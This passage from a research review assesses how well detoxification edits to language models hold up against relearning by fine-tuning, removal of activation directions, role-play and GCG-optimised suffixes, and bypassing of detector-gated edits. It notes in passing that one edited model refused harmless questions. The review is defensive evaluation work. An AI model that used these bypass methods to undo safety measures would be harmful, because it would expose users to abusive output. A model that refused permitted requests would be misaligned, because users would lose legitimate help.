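Later studies found similar recovery in larger models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues used one such method to lower a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single pass of training on that text brought accuracy back to about 77%, while training on other data restored it more slowly. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*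 (2026), a model regained nearly all of its score on a test of hazardous biology after 200 training steps of eight examples each. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it.

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because of which parts of a model's activations it changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning alters the dominant components, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to minor components were harder to reverse, and a method that targets them resisted relearning better.

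Retraining a model on the text it was meant to forget is a flawed test of whether that text remains in its weights, because the model may be learning it again. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays, retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. The retraining had not taught the model the second half, so any of those facts that returned were probably still in the weights.

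They found that edits to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the computation, which look facts up, resisted relearning better than edits to later components. Those later components, including attention heads, extract the facts and turn them into an answer. Methods that choose components by their effect on the output tended to edit the later ones, and so left the fact in the model, where another route could reach it.

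### Retraining models on toxic and harmless text

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on toxicity. They compared DPO with their own method, REPO, which changes a model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text using the model's internal activations. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original. They then trained the detoxified models on either ten toxic examples or a larger set of harmless ones (they give its size as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another). The table shows average toxicity scores on prompts not used in that training.

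| Stage | GPT-2 Medium, DPO | GPT-2 Medium, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| After ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| After harmless examples | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |

Relearning attacks with ten toxic examples undid 46% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium and 25% in Gemma-2B, compared with 29% and 15% of REPO's. Sepahvand and colleagues write in their abstract that REPO stops these attacks, but the results show only that it weakens them.

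Some of the increase may be new learning. After the same ten-example training, a GPT-2 Medium that the researchers had detoxified with another method, Circuit Breakers, scored 0.678, well above the original model's 0.513. Training the original model on the same ten examples would show how much toxicity the examples add by themselves, but the researchers do not report this. A researcher could also use Guo and colleagues' design to retrain a detoxified model on one kind of abuse, such as insults, and check whether threats return too.

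Training on harmless examples had almost no effect on GPT-2. The examples came from the preferred half of the data that DPO had used, so they may have reinforced the detoxification. The 0.304 figure for DPO in Gemma is less reliable, because the table gives identical results for toxic and harmless training on both of the study's test sets, which could be a copying error.

Other harmless data can have a much larger effect. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, took chat models that their developers had already made less toxic and trained them further on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. The percentages are the share of 2,400 prompts for which a hate-speech classifier labelled the model's output toxic.

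| Model family | Before the developer's tuning | After the developer's tuning | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 returned nearly to their original rates of toxicity, as one would expect if their developers had only suppressed it. Llama-2 did not, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than it was before its developer's tuning, so undoing earlier training can't be the whole explanation. The form of the training examples may matter as well as their content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of relearning from harmless data.

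### What a head edit leaves in place

Undoing a run-time head edit takes no retraining, because the original weights are unchanged. An edit to one head's weights is permanent but small. Zeroing one head's output matrix in GPT-2 Small changes 49,152 numbers, or about 0.04% of the model. The head's other matrices still select and collect the same information, so further training would only have to rebuild the output matrix. An inverted head is even easier to restore, because multiplying its output matrix by minus one again reverses the edit exactly.

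Setting all of the head's matrices and constant terms to zero is more thorough. Ordinary training then can't restore the head, because each matrix receives a training signal only if another is non-zero. But other heads and the feed-forward layers could still learn its function, as other neurons did in Lo and colleagues' models.

The feed-forward layers may not have much to learn for toxicity to return after a head edit. When Lee and colleagues followed the probability of one swear word through GPT-2 Medium, the layers that raised it most were all feed-forward layers. A head edit may make these layers promote toxic words less by changing their input, much as DPO does, but their toxic vectors remain. The same applies to the CausalDetox fine-tuning, and the claim that it permanently unlearns toxicity would need a test of how easily the model relearns it.

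Two findings from other edits suggest that head edits would do badly in such a test. Sepahvand and colleagues note that REPO changed the weights more than DPO and resisted relearning better, in line with earlier work on unlearning. A typical head edit changes very few weights. Guo and colleagues found that knowledge survives edits to the extraction stage, and the heads edited for toxicity may belong to a similar stage, since in two of the three studies they were selected by the words they promote. But toxicity is not a single fact retrieved by one layer, so the comparison may not hold.

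### Access to the weights and access by prompt

A remaining capacity for toxicity matters most when other people can download the edited model and change it. If the original model is also public, they can use that instead, so the edit protects only people who want a less toxic model.

Sepahvand and colleagues tested another attack that requires access to the model's internals. They measured the average difference between the activations of the original and detoxified models, then removed that direction from the detoxified model as it ran. An attacker who has the original model has little need for this attack, but it tests the idea that DPO works by adding an offset. The attack undid about 31% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in Gemma-2B, so a single fixed offset per layer explains only part of what DPO does.

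Altering a public model to remove its restrictions does not always make it much more toxic. Hawkins and colleagues tested popular variants that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. An "uncensored" Llama-2 gave toxic output on 10% of prompts, up from 6.3%, but a similar variant of Gemma-2 did so on only 0.8%, up from 0.6%. Training on the Dolly dataset had raised Gemma-2's rate to 6.0%, so its low toxicity evidently depended on more than refusing requests.

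Keeping the weights private is not enough if customers can pay to fine-tune the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on Dolly produced a death threat and a sexual insult, behaviour that the researchers had not seen in the original. A company that keeps the weights can at least repair the fine-tuned model before customers use it. In the Gauss-Newton study, reapplying the original unlearning update after fine-tuning lowered the hazardous-biology score again, even in models trained directly on the material the unlearning was meant to remove. A company could likewise keep a head edit switched on after fine-tuning, but it would have to measure toxicity again, because the training may have moved toxic behaviour to other components.

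When people can only send prompts, leftover toxic vectors are a risk only if some text activates them strongly enough. Lee and colleagues say their findings explain jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, but they reactivated toxicity by changing weights and tested no jailbreaks.

A model can pass every prompt-based test for a capacity that its weights still hold. Xu and colleagues found that, in some cases of heavy unlearning, hostile prompts, jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt all failed to recover the lost knowledge, but brief fine-tuning restored it. Those models had also lost much of their unrelated ability, so they were not usable examples of safe unlearning.

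## Rephrased, role-play and machine-optimised prompts

Most users of an edited model can only send it prompts. Whether they can still get toxic text from it depends on the prompts they try, so a low toxicity score on one set of prompts is weak evidence of how the model responds to others.

### Five levels of difficulty

Prompt tests differ in how closely testers tailor the prompts to the model. The table lists the tests in order, starting with those an edited model should pass most easily.

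| Prompts | How testers get them | Head edits tested on them |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | Hold back part of the data used to make the edit | CausalDetox |
| Paraphrases and implicit hate | Reword toxic prompts, or use hateful text without slurs | CausalDetox, in part |
| Role-play and other handwritten attacks | Collect prompts that people wrote to get around safety training | The Mistral edit by Basile and colleagues, in part |
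| Suffixes optimised on the original model | Run a search program on the unedited model | None of the three |
| Suffixes optimised on the edited model | Run the program again after the edit | None of the three |

A role-play prompt asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules or manners. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, found by a search program, that makes a chosen toxic reply more likely when added to the end of a prompt. As a rule of thumb, optimised suffixes are stronger attacks than handwritten prompts, but a handwritten prompt may work where an optimised suffix fails.

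The GPT-2 edit has no clear place in the table because Pettyjohn may not have tested it on new prompts. The same doubt applies to the engineered TET prompts Basile and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues tested CausalDetox only by having the model continue short sentences, without role-play.

### How a new prompt gets past an edit

Pettyjohn and Basile et al. both used lists of toxic words to help choose heads, and such lists can miss abuse expressed in ordinary words. Wang et al.'s instructions to raters include the claim that illegal immigrants come to steal jobs and commit crimes, which is hateful but contains no slur or swear word. Subtracting a direction for toxic tokens would probably have little direct effect on the logit of a word like "jobs", so the sentence would stay about as likely as before.

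Steering vectors don't need a word list, but most of them are averages over many examples. Suppose the examples fall into $k$ equally common kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and each kind shifts a head's output by an amount $s$ in its own direction, perpendicular to the rest. The average shift along any one of these directions is then only

$$\frac{s}{k}$$

With four kinds of toxicity, a vector that reverses the average shift corrects only a quarter of each. A stronger edit can compensate, but it also weakens the model's other abilities somewhat. If a kind of toxicity is missing from the examples and its direction is perpendicular to the others, strengthening the edit won't help, because the vector has no component in that direction.

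Wang and colleagues give the same reason for their local steering, which builds a vector for each input from the most similar stored examples. Their results on ToxiGen offer little support for it. With 36 heads steered at normal strength, the single global vector lowered the toxicity score of LLaMA-3-8B from 0.250 to 0.183. Only one of the five local settings did better, at 0.173, and the other four scored between 0.211 and 0.236. The setting that used the fewest examples, and so adapted most closely to the input, did worst, perhaps because averages over a few examples are too noisy. The stored examples are also short sentences, so a role-play prompt would still get a vector built from short sentences.

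An edit can also fail when its direction is right, because a prompt can raise the toxic word's score through components the edit didn't change. Suppose a fixed steering vector lowers a slur's lead over a neutral word by 2 logits. On an ordinary prompt where the lead is 0.5, the slur's probability falls from 62% to 18%. If a role-play prompt raises the lead to 3, the probability falls only from 95% to 73%.

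### Hate without toxic words

The best evidence on implicit hate comes from other methods. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) scored the same generated text with two classifiers. One was Detoxify, which they describe as trained mostly on explicit toxicity. The other was trained to recognise implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping.

Their method, IF-GUIDE, estimates which tokens in the training data make a model more toxic, then trains the model with a penalty for predicting those tokens, so it is not a localised edit. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, this left 20% of the original toxicity according to Detoxify and 45% according to the implicit classifier. Both figures are averages of the worst score among 25 continuations of each prompt. A method that steers the model's word choices with a second model left 28% and 52%. Both methods therefore look considerably better on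 Detoxify, which is tuned to explicit abuse, than on the implicit classifier. DPO, by contrast, left about three-quarters of the toxicity on either measure.

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) report a larger gap after editing feed-forward layers. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from a model's activations. They then found the feed-forward input vectors that pointed most nearly opposite to the classifier's toxic direction, and added that direction to them. This was meant to activate neurons that are usually inactive in toxic text, so that their output would push the model away from toxicity. The edit changed 16,384 vectors in LLaMA2-7B, about 5% of its feed-forward input vectors.

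They tested it on a difficult subset of RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxiGen, a dataset designed around implicit hate. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained.

| Model and method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Left on RealToxicityPrompts | Left on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, edit | 51.4 → 5.2 | 79.1 → 39.9 | 10% | 50% |
| LLaMA2-7B, DPO | 51.4 → 8.5 | 79.1 → 68.7 | 17% | 87% |
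| CodeLLaMA-7B, edit | 48.2 → 10.9 | 83.5 → 43.6 | 23% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B, edit | 46.9 → 7.7 | 83.1 → 32.5 | 16% | 39% |
| LLaMA2-70B, edit | 43.5 → 11.8 | 84.2 → 67.7 | 27% | 80% |

In every row, much more toxicity remained on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the benchmarks differ in more than how openly hateful they are. But testing only on RealToxicityPrompts would have made the LLaMA2-70B edit look much more thorough than it was.

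CausalDetox does not show this pattern, since in most cases it helped least on the openly abusive ParaDetox sentences. This could mean that the selected heads carry implicit hate as well as insults. But Wang and colleagues scored the text with Detoxify, which may have missed some implicit hate that the edit left in place. Their human raters were told to count implicit toxicity, but they saw only 20 prompts from each dataset.

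### Attacks that people wrote in advance

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeEdit, a benchmark for testing whether an edit survives handwritten attacks. The researchers had GPT-4 write 540 harmful questions in nine categories, then combined these with 48 attack prompts that they collected from websites and earlier papers or wrote themselves. A classifier they trained, which is about 97% accurate, labels each response as safe or unsafe.

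Much of SafeEdit covers harms other than toxic language. One sample question asks where to sell stolen art, and the safe response is a refusal. Head edits are usually meant to make a model less abusive without teaching it to refuse, so SafeEdit scores can't predict how well such an edit would work. The benchmark is still useful because it separates different kinds of generalisation.

In the standard test, researchers edit the model with one example, a question $q$ inside an attack prompt $a$. The first measure, defence success, checks the response to that same input. Four measures of defence generalisation then change one or both parts:

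| Measure | Question | Attack prompt | Unedited | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success | $q$ | $a$ | 44.4% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Question only | $q$ | None | 84.3% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| Other attack | $q$ | Different | 22.0% | 47.5% | 77.3% |
| Other question | Different | $a$ | 46.6% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Other question and attack | Different | Different | 21.2% | 38.8% | 77.5% |

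Each percentage is the share of LLaMA2-7B-Chat's responses that were safe. FT-L is an older editing method, and DINM is the method the researchers propose.

The FT-L column shows that a narrow test can mislead. After the edit, the model resisted the same attack almost perfectly, even with a new question. With a different attack on the original question, it gave a safe response less than half the time. The edit had evidently taught the model to react to the original attack prompt far more than to the harmful request inside it.

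DINM generalised better. It works in four steps:

1. Run a safe and an unsafe response to the same attack through the model, and find the layer $\ell$ where the residual streams differ most, that is, where $\|h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\|$ is largest.
2. Train only the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward network to make the safe response more likely.
3. During this training, penalise any change in the model's predictions on an ordinary request.
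4. Add a fixed sentence to the end of every user's prompt, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

The last step is not an edit at all, and it accounts for much of the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the sentence and the edited weights separately. These are the shares of safe responses when both the question and the attack were new:

| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
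|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Edited weights only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Added sentence only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Both | 77.5% | 93.6% |

On the prompts furthest from the editing example, the added sentence did more than the edit in both models. The two work well together, but a claim that editing made the model robust should be based on the second row.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that DINM attempts to erase toxic regions of the model, while DPO only steers around them, though they call this account hypothetical. According to a classifier like the one Lee and colleagues used, the toxicity of the edited weights fell by 2.72%, which is small compared with the improvement of more than 50 points on some measures. Some of that improvement came from refusing too much. For example, the edited Mistral sometimes refused to say which city hosts the International Criminal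 Court.

### A detector in front of the edit

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, tried to avoid needless refusals by applying an edit only when it seems necessary. Their method, ToxEdit, keeps the original feed-forward matrix in one layer and adds an edited copy. A linear classifier reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The model uses the edited copy if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and the original otherwise.

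On SafeEdit's four generalisation measures, ToxEdit averaged 98.6% safe responses in LLaMA3-8B, 98.7% in LLaMA2-7B and 98.0% in Mistral-7B. The unedited models averaged between 21% and 44%. The edited models' responses to harmless requests stayed close to those of the unedited models.

However, Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts from SafeEdit, the same benchmark that supplied the test prompts. They used 4,000 harmful prompts, including both plain questions and jailbreaks, and 2,000 harmless ones, all from SafeEdit's training set. The benchmark combines only 48 attack prompts with other text to make thousands of test cases, so a classifier trained on part of it can learn roughly what the attacks look like.

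In a further experiment, the researchers left the jailbreak prompts out of the classifier's training data. The share of safe responses in LLaMA3-8B fell from 99.0% to 75.9% for a new attack on the same question, and from 98.7% to 74.4% for a new attack on a new question. Both lower figures are still far above the unedited model's 31%, so the classifier learned something general about harmful requests. But the failure rate rose from about one prompt in a hundred to about one in four. The results without jailbreak training are probably a better guide to kinds of attack the developers did not anticipate.

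ToxEdit also has an obvious weak point, because it runs any prompt that its classifier labels harmless through the original weights. An attacker can therefore avoid the edit by fooling one linear classifier. The attack must then succeed against the unedited model, and most of SafeEdit's attacks already do.

A head edit that switches on only for suspicious prompts would have the same weakness. An edit that is always on, like those in the three head-editing studies, can't be bypassed this way, but it also affects harmless text.

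Model Surgery's jailbreak test used a different fixed set of prompts. Wang, Yue and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B-Chat using a classifier trained on 500 responses to jailbreak prompts, some refusals and some harmful. The edit raised the model's refusal rate on a published jailbreak benchmark from 64.6% to 77.4%, but the model still answered more than a fifth of the prompts.

This edit was separate from the one that reduced toxicity and was made in a different version of the model, so the result doesn't show how the detoxified LLaMA2-7B would respond to jailbreaks. Reversing the sign of the jailbreak edit lowered the refusal rate to 49.5%, which shows that the technique can weaken a model's defences as well as strengthen them.

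### Suffixes optimised by a program

Coalson and colleagues also tested suffixes found by a search algorithm called GCG. For each of 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a highly toxic continuation, the algorithm searched for a suffix that made that continuation more likely. They counted an attack as successful if the model's reply scored at least 0.5 on Detoxify. The model always picked its most likely next token, so the results did not depend on random sampling.

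The experiment compared three versions of Pythia-410M: the original, one trained with DPO and one trained with IF-GUIDE. Success rates were low without the suffixes. With them, the rates rose to between 0.39 and 0.43 for the original and DPO versions and to 0.22 for the IF-GUIDE version.

DPO's advantage almost disappeared under attack. On ordinary prompts, DPO had lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 57.5% to 40.3%. With the optimised suffixes, the DPO and original versions differed by at most four prompts in a hundred. Coalson and colleagues trained the DPO version on Lee and colleagues' preference data, so the experiment also tests Lee and colleagues' suggestion that toxicity bypassed by DPO remains open to attack. The result is consistent with this suggestion, but does not show which components the suffixes acted on.

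With 100 prompts, the difference between IF-GUIDE and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be explained by where toxic words gain probability inside the model. The researchers applied the unembedding matrix after each layer of Pythia-1B, using prompts for which the original model predicted a toxic next word. In the original and DPO versions, toxic words began to gain probability around layer 10. DPO changed this only in the last three layers, lowering the average final probability from 0.16 to 0.13. In the IF-GUIDE version, the average probability never rose above 0.004. A suffix might therefore only have to undo a small late correction in the DPO version, but have to raise the toxic word's probability from near zero in the IF-GUIDE version.

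One of Coalson and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on their conclusion that IF-GUIDE avoids toxic concepts entirely. They estimated a toxicity direction in the last layer of the IF-GUIDE version, and adding its reverse at sufficient strength raised both toxicity measures to 1.0. This does not prove hidden toxicity, because a strong enough push in the last layer may force out words that a model would never otherwise use. But the researchers interpret the result as a sign that the model actively suppresses toxic output, which is hard to reconcile with its having no toxic concepts to suppress. In addition, 22 of the 100 attacks still worked.

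These results are limited evidence about head edits. IF-GUIDE could affect every weight during training, whereas a head edit, like DPO, changes the weights very little. If that similarity matters, head edits would lose much of their benefit under optimised suffixes, but one attack on a different method in a 410-million-parameter model is not enough to show this.

### Which model the attacker optimises against

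The main account of the IF-GUIDE experiment does not specify whether the researchers ran the search separately on each version of the model. The result for a head edit could depend on whether the search was run this way.

An edit that blocks adversarial suffixes found on the original model may not block those found on the edited model. Suppose a program finds a suffix for the original model that raises a slur's lead by 4 logits, 3 of them through one attention head. If a developer then silences that head, the suffix adds only 1 logit, and the attack may fail. But the program found that suffix while the head still worked, so it did not have to use other routes. When the program is run on the edited model, the silenced head can no longer contribute to the slur's lead, so the search will favour suffixes that work through feed-forward layers or other heads, and it might find one that again adds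 4 logits.

A test with suffixes optimised on the original model can therefore make an edit look more robust than it is. It is still a fair test of one realistic threat, in which a company edits a public model and keeps the edited weights private, and outsiders optimise suffixes on the public version and try them on the company's service.

The hardest test on the scale, optimising prompts on the edited model, usually requires the model's weights, and people who have the weights can often undo the edit instead. The test is still useful because attackers without the weights can also adapt, by changing a prompt, reading the reply and trying again. A search with full access is a quick way to estimate what a patient attacker without the weights might eventually find, though it may also find suffixes that nobody would reach through prompts alone.

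### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Every handwritten attack set described here existed before the edit that it tested, or at least did not change in response to it. A fixed set measures something different from what an attacker cares about. Let $T(p) = 1$ if prompt $p$ draws toxic text from the edited model and 0 if it does not. Testers with a fixed set $A$ report

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} T(p)$$

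while an attacker who can try any prompt in a much larger set $P$ succeeds if

$$\max_{p \in P} T(p) = 1$$

The average success rate across attacks can be 2% while the maximum is 100%. If each new attack had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Similar prompts tend to fail together, which lowers the attacker's chance, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it.

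Fixed test sets also lose value as people use them. Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its attacks, as Lu and colleagues did with SafeEdit's training set. This is legitimate and makes the model safer against those attacks, but the score then partly measures how well the developers prepared for the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users may keep attacking a deployed model and suggest that developers may need to edit it repeatedly. Each round would address known attacks, and attackers could then adapt again.

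A more informative test of a head edit would optimise one set of suffixes on the original model and another on the edited model, using the same prompts and the same amount of computation, then try both sets on both models. If the old suffixes fail on the edited model but the new ones work as well as the old ones did on the original, the edit has only closed one route. If the new suffixes also succeed much less often, the edit has made the model harder to attack, at least for that search method and that amount of computation.

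The test should use suffixes that contain no toxic words the model could copy. Researchers should also repeat the search on a model with randomly chosen heads edited, since any change to the weights or activations might make suffixes tuned to the original model less effective.

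## Whether lower toxicity scores are real, and whether they survive combined edits and other languages

An attack on an edited model also fails if the edit has left the model unable to write a sentence. Safety classifiers count a reply such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." as safe because it contains no harmful content. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found replies like this in most of the models they edited.

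Researchers have studied knowledge editing, a family of methods that others developed to correct single facts in a model's weights. To detoxify a model this way, a researcher supplies an attack prompt and a safe reply, and the method changes some weights to make the model more likely to give that reply.

Dong and colleagues used two methods, DINM and FT-M, to edit six open models with seven to eight billion parameters. DINM came with the SafeEdit benchmark and searches for a toxic layer before training. FT-M refines the older FT-L and skips that search.

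The main test set had 100 attacks, 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from LinguaSafe, a multilingual benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translated them from English into eight languages and judged whether the replies were safe. Like other SafeEdit results, these results concern unsafe answers more than abusive language.

### Pseudo-detoxification

Dong and colleagues call it pseudo-detoxification when an edited model "consistently produces outputs classified as safe, yet fails to generate meaningful or informative responses". To detect it, they wrote a program that flags a reply if one token dominates it, repeated phrases cover most of it, or it ends in a loop. They then counted a reply as a failure if it was unsafe or repetitive.

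Suppose a model gives 40 unsafe replies and 10 coherent refusals to 50 attacks. After an edit, it gives 2 unsafe replies, the same 10 refusals and 38 replies that repeat one word. The share of replies that a classifier labels safe rises from 20% to 96%, but the number of unsafe or incoherent replies stays at 40.

Average toxicity scores have the same weakness. If the average is $t$, and an edit turns a random fraction $r$ of the outputs into text that scores zero without changing the rest, the new average is

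$$(1-r)\,t$$

A 30% fall in toxicity could mean that 30% of the outputs are broken. Empty replies would also lower the toxicity score, and a program that checks only for repetition would miss them.

### What perplexity, fluency ratings and human readers catch

Researchers measure perplexity in two ways, which catch different failures. They can test how well the edited model predicts ordinary text, which reveals general damage. Or they can have another model, often the original, score the edited model's output. That catches gibberish, because jumbled words are hard to predict, but it can miss loops. Suppose the scoring model gives the first ten tokens of a 100-token loop a probability of 1% each and the other 90 a probability of 99%. The perplexity is

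$$\exp\left(-\frac{10\ln 0.01 + 90\ln 0.99}{100}\right) \approx 1.6$$

Unedited LLaMA-3-8B scored about 13 in the CausalDetox tests, so the loop would look better than normal text.

Median perplexity can look normal even when almost half of the outputs are broken. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) uses the median because a few broken outputs, even from unedited models, create extreme values. The paper also reports the share of distinct words and phrases, which would expose repetitive loops. After Aya-23, a multilingual model, was detoxified, its share of distinct two-word phrases fell from 0.781 to 0.660.

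A fluency judge, usually another language model, can detect loops and gibberish. Unless its instructions cover these cases, it may rate a well-written reply highly even if the reply is in the wrong language or on the wrong subject. It can also miss a small loss of quality. When Wang and colleagues steered 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B, the judge's average rating over their three datasets stayed at 1.46 out of 2. Human raters' average fell from 1.89 to 1.79, but their sample was small enough that the drop could be due to chance.

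People are also better able to notice contempt expressed in polite words, and their judgement can help when classifiers disagree, as LlamaGuard and PolyGuard did about Beniwal and Singh's attention edits. But readers catch only the problems they look for. Dong and colleagues had two people label replies from Qwen2-7B, and their labels matched the classifier's at least 95% of the time. The comparison covered only whether replies were unsafe, and Qwen2-7B was the model that degenerated least. A reader and a classifier can both label "Car. Car. Car." as not unsafe, so their agreement does not validate the scores of the models that produced loops.

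### Sensitivity to the edit settings

Dong and colleagues first tested the effect of edit strength on 50 SafeEdit attacks. With ten training steps of DINM at a learning rate (step size) of 0.0005, unsafe replies almost disappeared in all six models, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost only repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition, and its output also degenerated when they used FT-M instead of DINM.

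They then tried five learning rates and up to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally gave fewer unsafe replies and more repetition. In Mistral-7B, low learning rates avoided the worst repetition but left a moderate number of unsafe replies, regardless of the number of steps.

For later tests, they chose settings for each model according to the number of failures. The table shows these settings for DINM and the results of applying ten edits in sequence.

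| Model | Learning rate | Steps per edit | Result of ten edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.0001 | 14 | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama3-8B | 0.00005 | 6 | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00005 | 2 | Severe repetition |
| Ministral-8B | 0.00005 | 12 | More unsafe replies, no repetition |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0005 | 13 | Results worsened after eight edits |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0005 | 13 | Severe repetition |

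The learning rate chosen for Qwen2-7B is ten times the one for Mistral-7B, so settings that work for one model may ruin another. Even with careful tuning, detoxification in English became less effective in several models when Dong and colleagues moved from the attacks used for tuning to the larger test set.

### Editing several behaviours together

In the sequence test, Dong and colleagues applied each edit to the model produced by the previous one, and after every edit they tested the model on all ten attacks. They argue that a robust method should steadily reduce failures as the edits accumulate, but this happened only with Llama2-7B.

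With ten attacks, a single reply changes the failure rate by ten percentage points, and the paper tested only one order. It points out that a robust method should work in any order, so one failure is informative. The same reasoning makes Llama2-7B's success less certain, since another order might have failed.

Some of the damage from the edits may have come from too much training rather than from conflict between behaviours. If each edit used the tuned settings, ten edits to Qwen2-7B took 130 steps, compared with at most 15 in the tuning experiment. This explanation fits Ministral-8B less well, because that model became less safe without becoming repetitive.

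### Editing in one language and testing in another

Dong and colleagues also tested each model in the language used to edit it, for all nine languages. Only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently. In the other models, DINM was much less effective, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages.

They then edited the models in English and tested them in the other languages. DINM on Qwen2-7B again did best, and they conclude that FT-M shows little evidence of transfer. Their human evaluation gives exact counts for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese, each the number of unsafe replies to 100 attacks.

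| Method | Language of edit | Language of test | Before | After, classifier | After, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 | 41 |

The FT-M counts fit that conclusion poorly. Editing in English halved the number of unsafe replies in Chinese, while editing in Chinese hardly reduced it. FT-M made this model repetitive in the tuning experiment, and these counts don't account for repetition, so it could explain some of the fall.

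### Other evidence on transfer between languages

Li, Yong and Bach found much better transfer in 2024. They trained multilingual models with DPO on about 25,000 English preference pairs and tested them in 17 languages. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Llama3-8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

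They also edited mGPT, using English text to identify 36 of its 196,608 feed-forward neurons that promoted toxic words, then lowering those neurons' activations while the model ran. The average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. They give no fluency score with this figure, so some of the fall may be pseudo-detoxification. But several of the neurons promote related words in many languages, which could explain why an edit based on English text would also reduce toxicity in other languages.

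Dong and colleagues made edits from single examples and measured answers to harmful requests, while Li, Yong and Bach mostly used thousands of examples and measured toxic continuations. Head edits also target toxic continuations, so Li, Yong and Bach's 2024 result is closer to head editing in that respect.

Even there, transfer to some languages was weaker. Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least training text. The reduction correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's activations could be used to match sentences to their English translations.

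Toxicity can also fall because the model stops using the prompt's language. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024), a Llama 3.1 model detoxified in English gave a non-toxic answer to a German prompt but no longer answered in German. Across the study, when debiasing or detoxification transferred to other languages, the quality of the text in those languages also fell. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored toxicity only for output in the prompt's language, so a switch to English did not count as detoxification.

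Another kind of fine-tuning gave less consistent results. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured toxicity in seven. Training Aya Expanse on Spanish lowered its average toxicity by 10.41 points, from 23.05 on a 100-point scale. Training it on English raised the average by 1.97 points and raised toxicity in Russian by 12.87. The paper's text reports a 2.34-point reduction from training on English, but its table gives that figure for Arabic.

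Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) got better results in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* by using data from each language to edit feed-forward weights. They changed selected neurons so that harmful requests in other languages would activate them much as English ones do. The table shows the number of unsafe replies to 313 harmful requests.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
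|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

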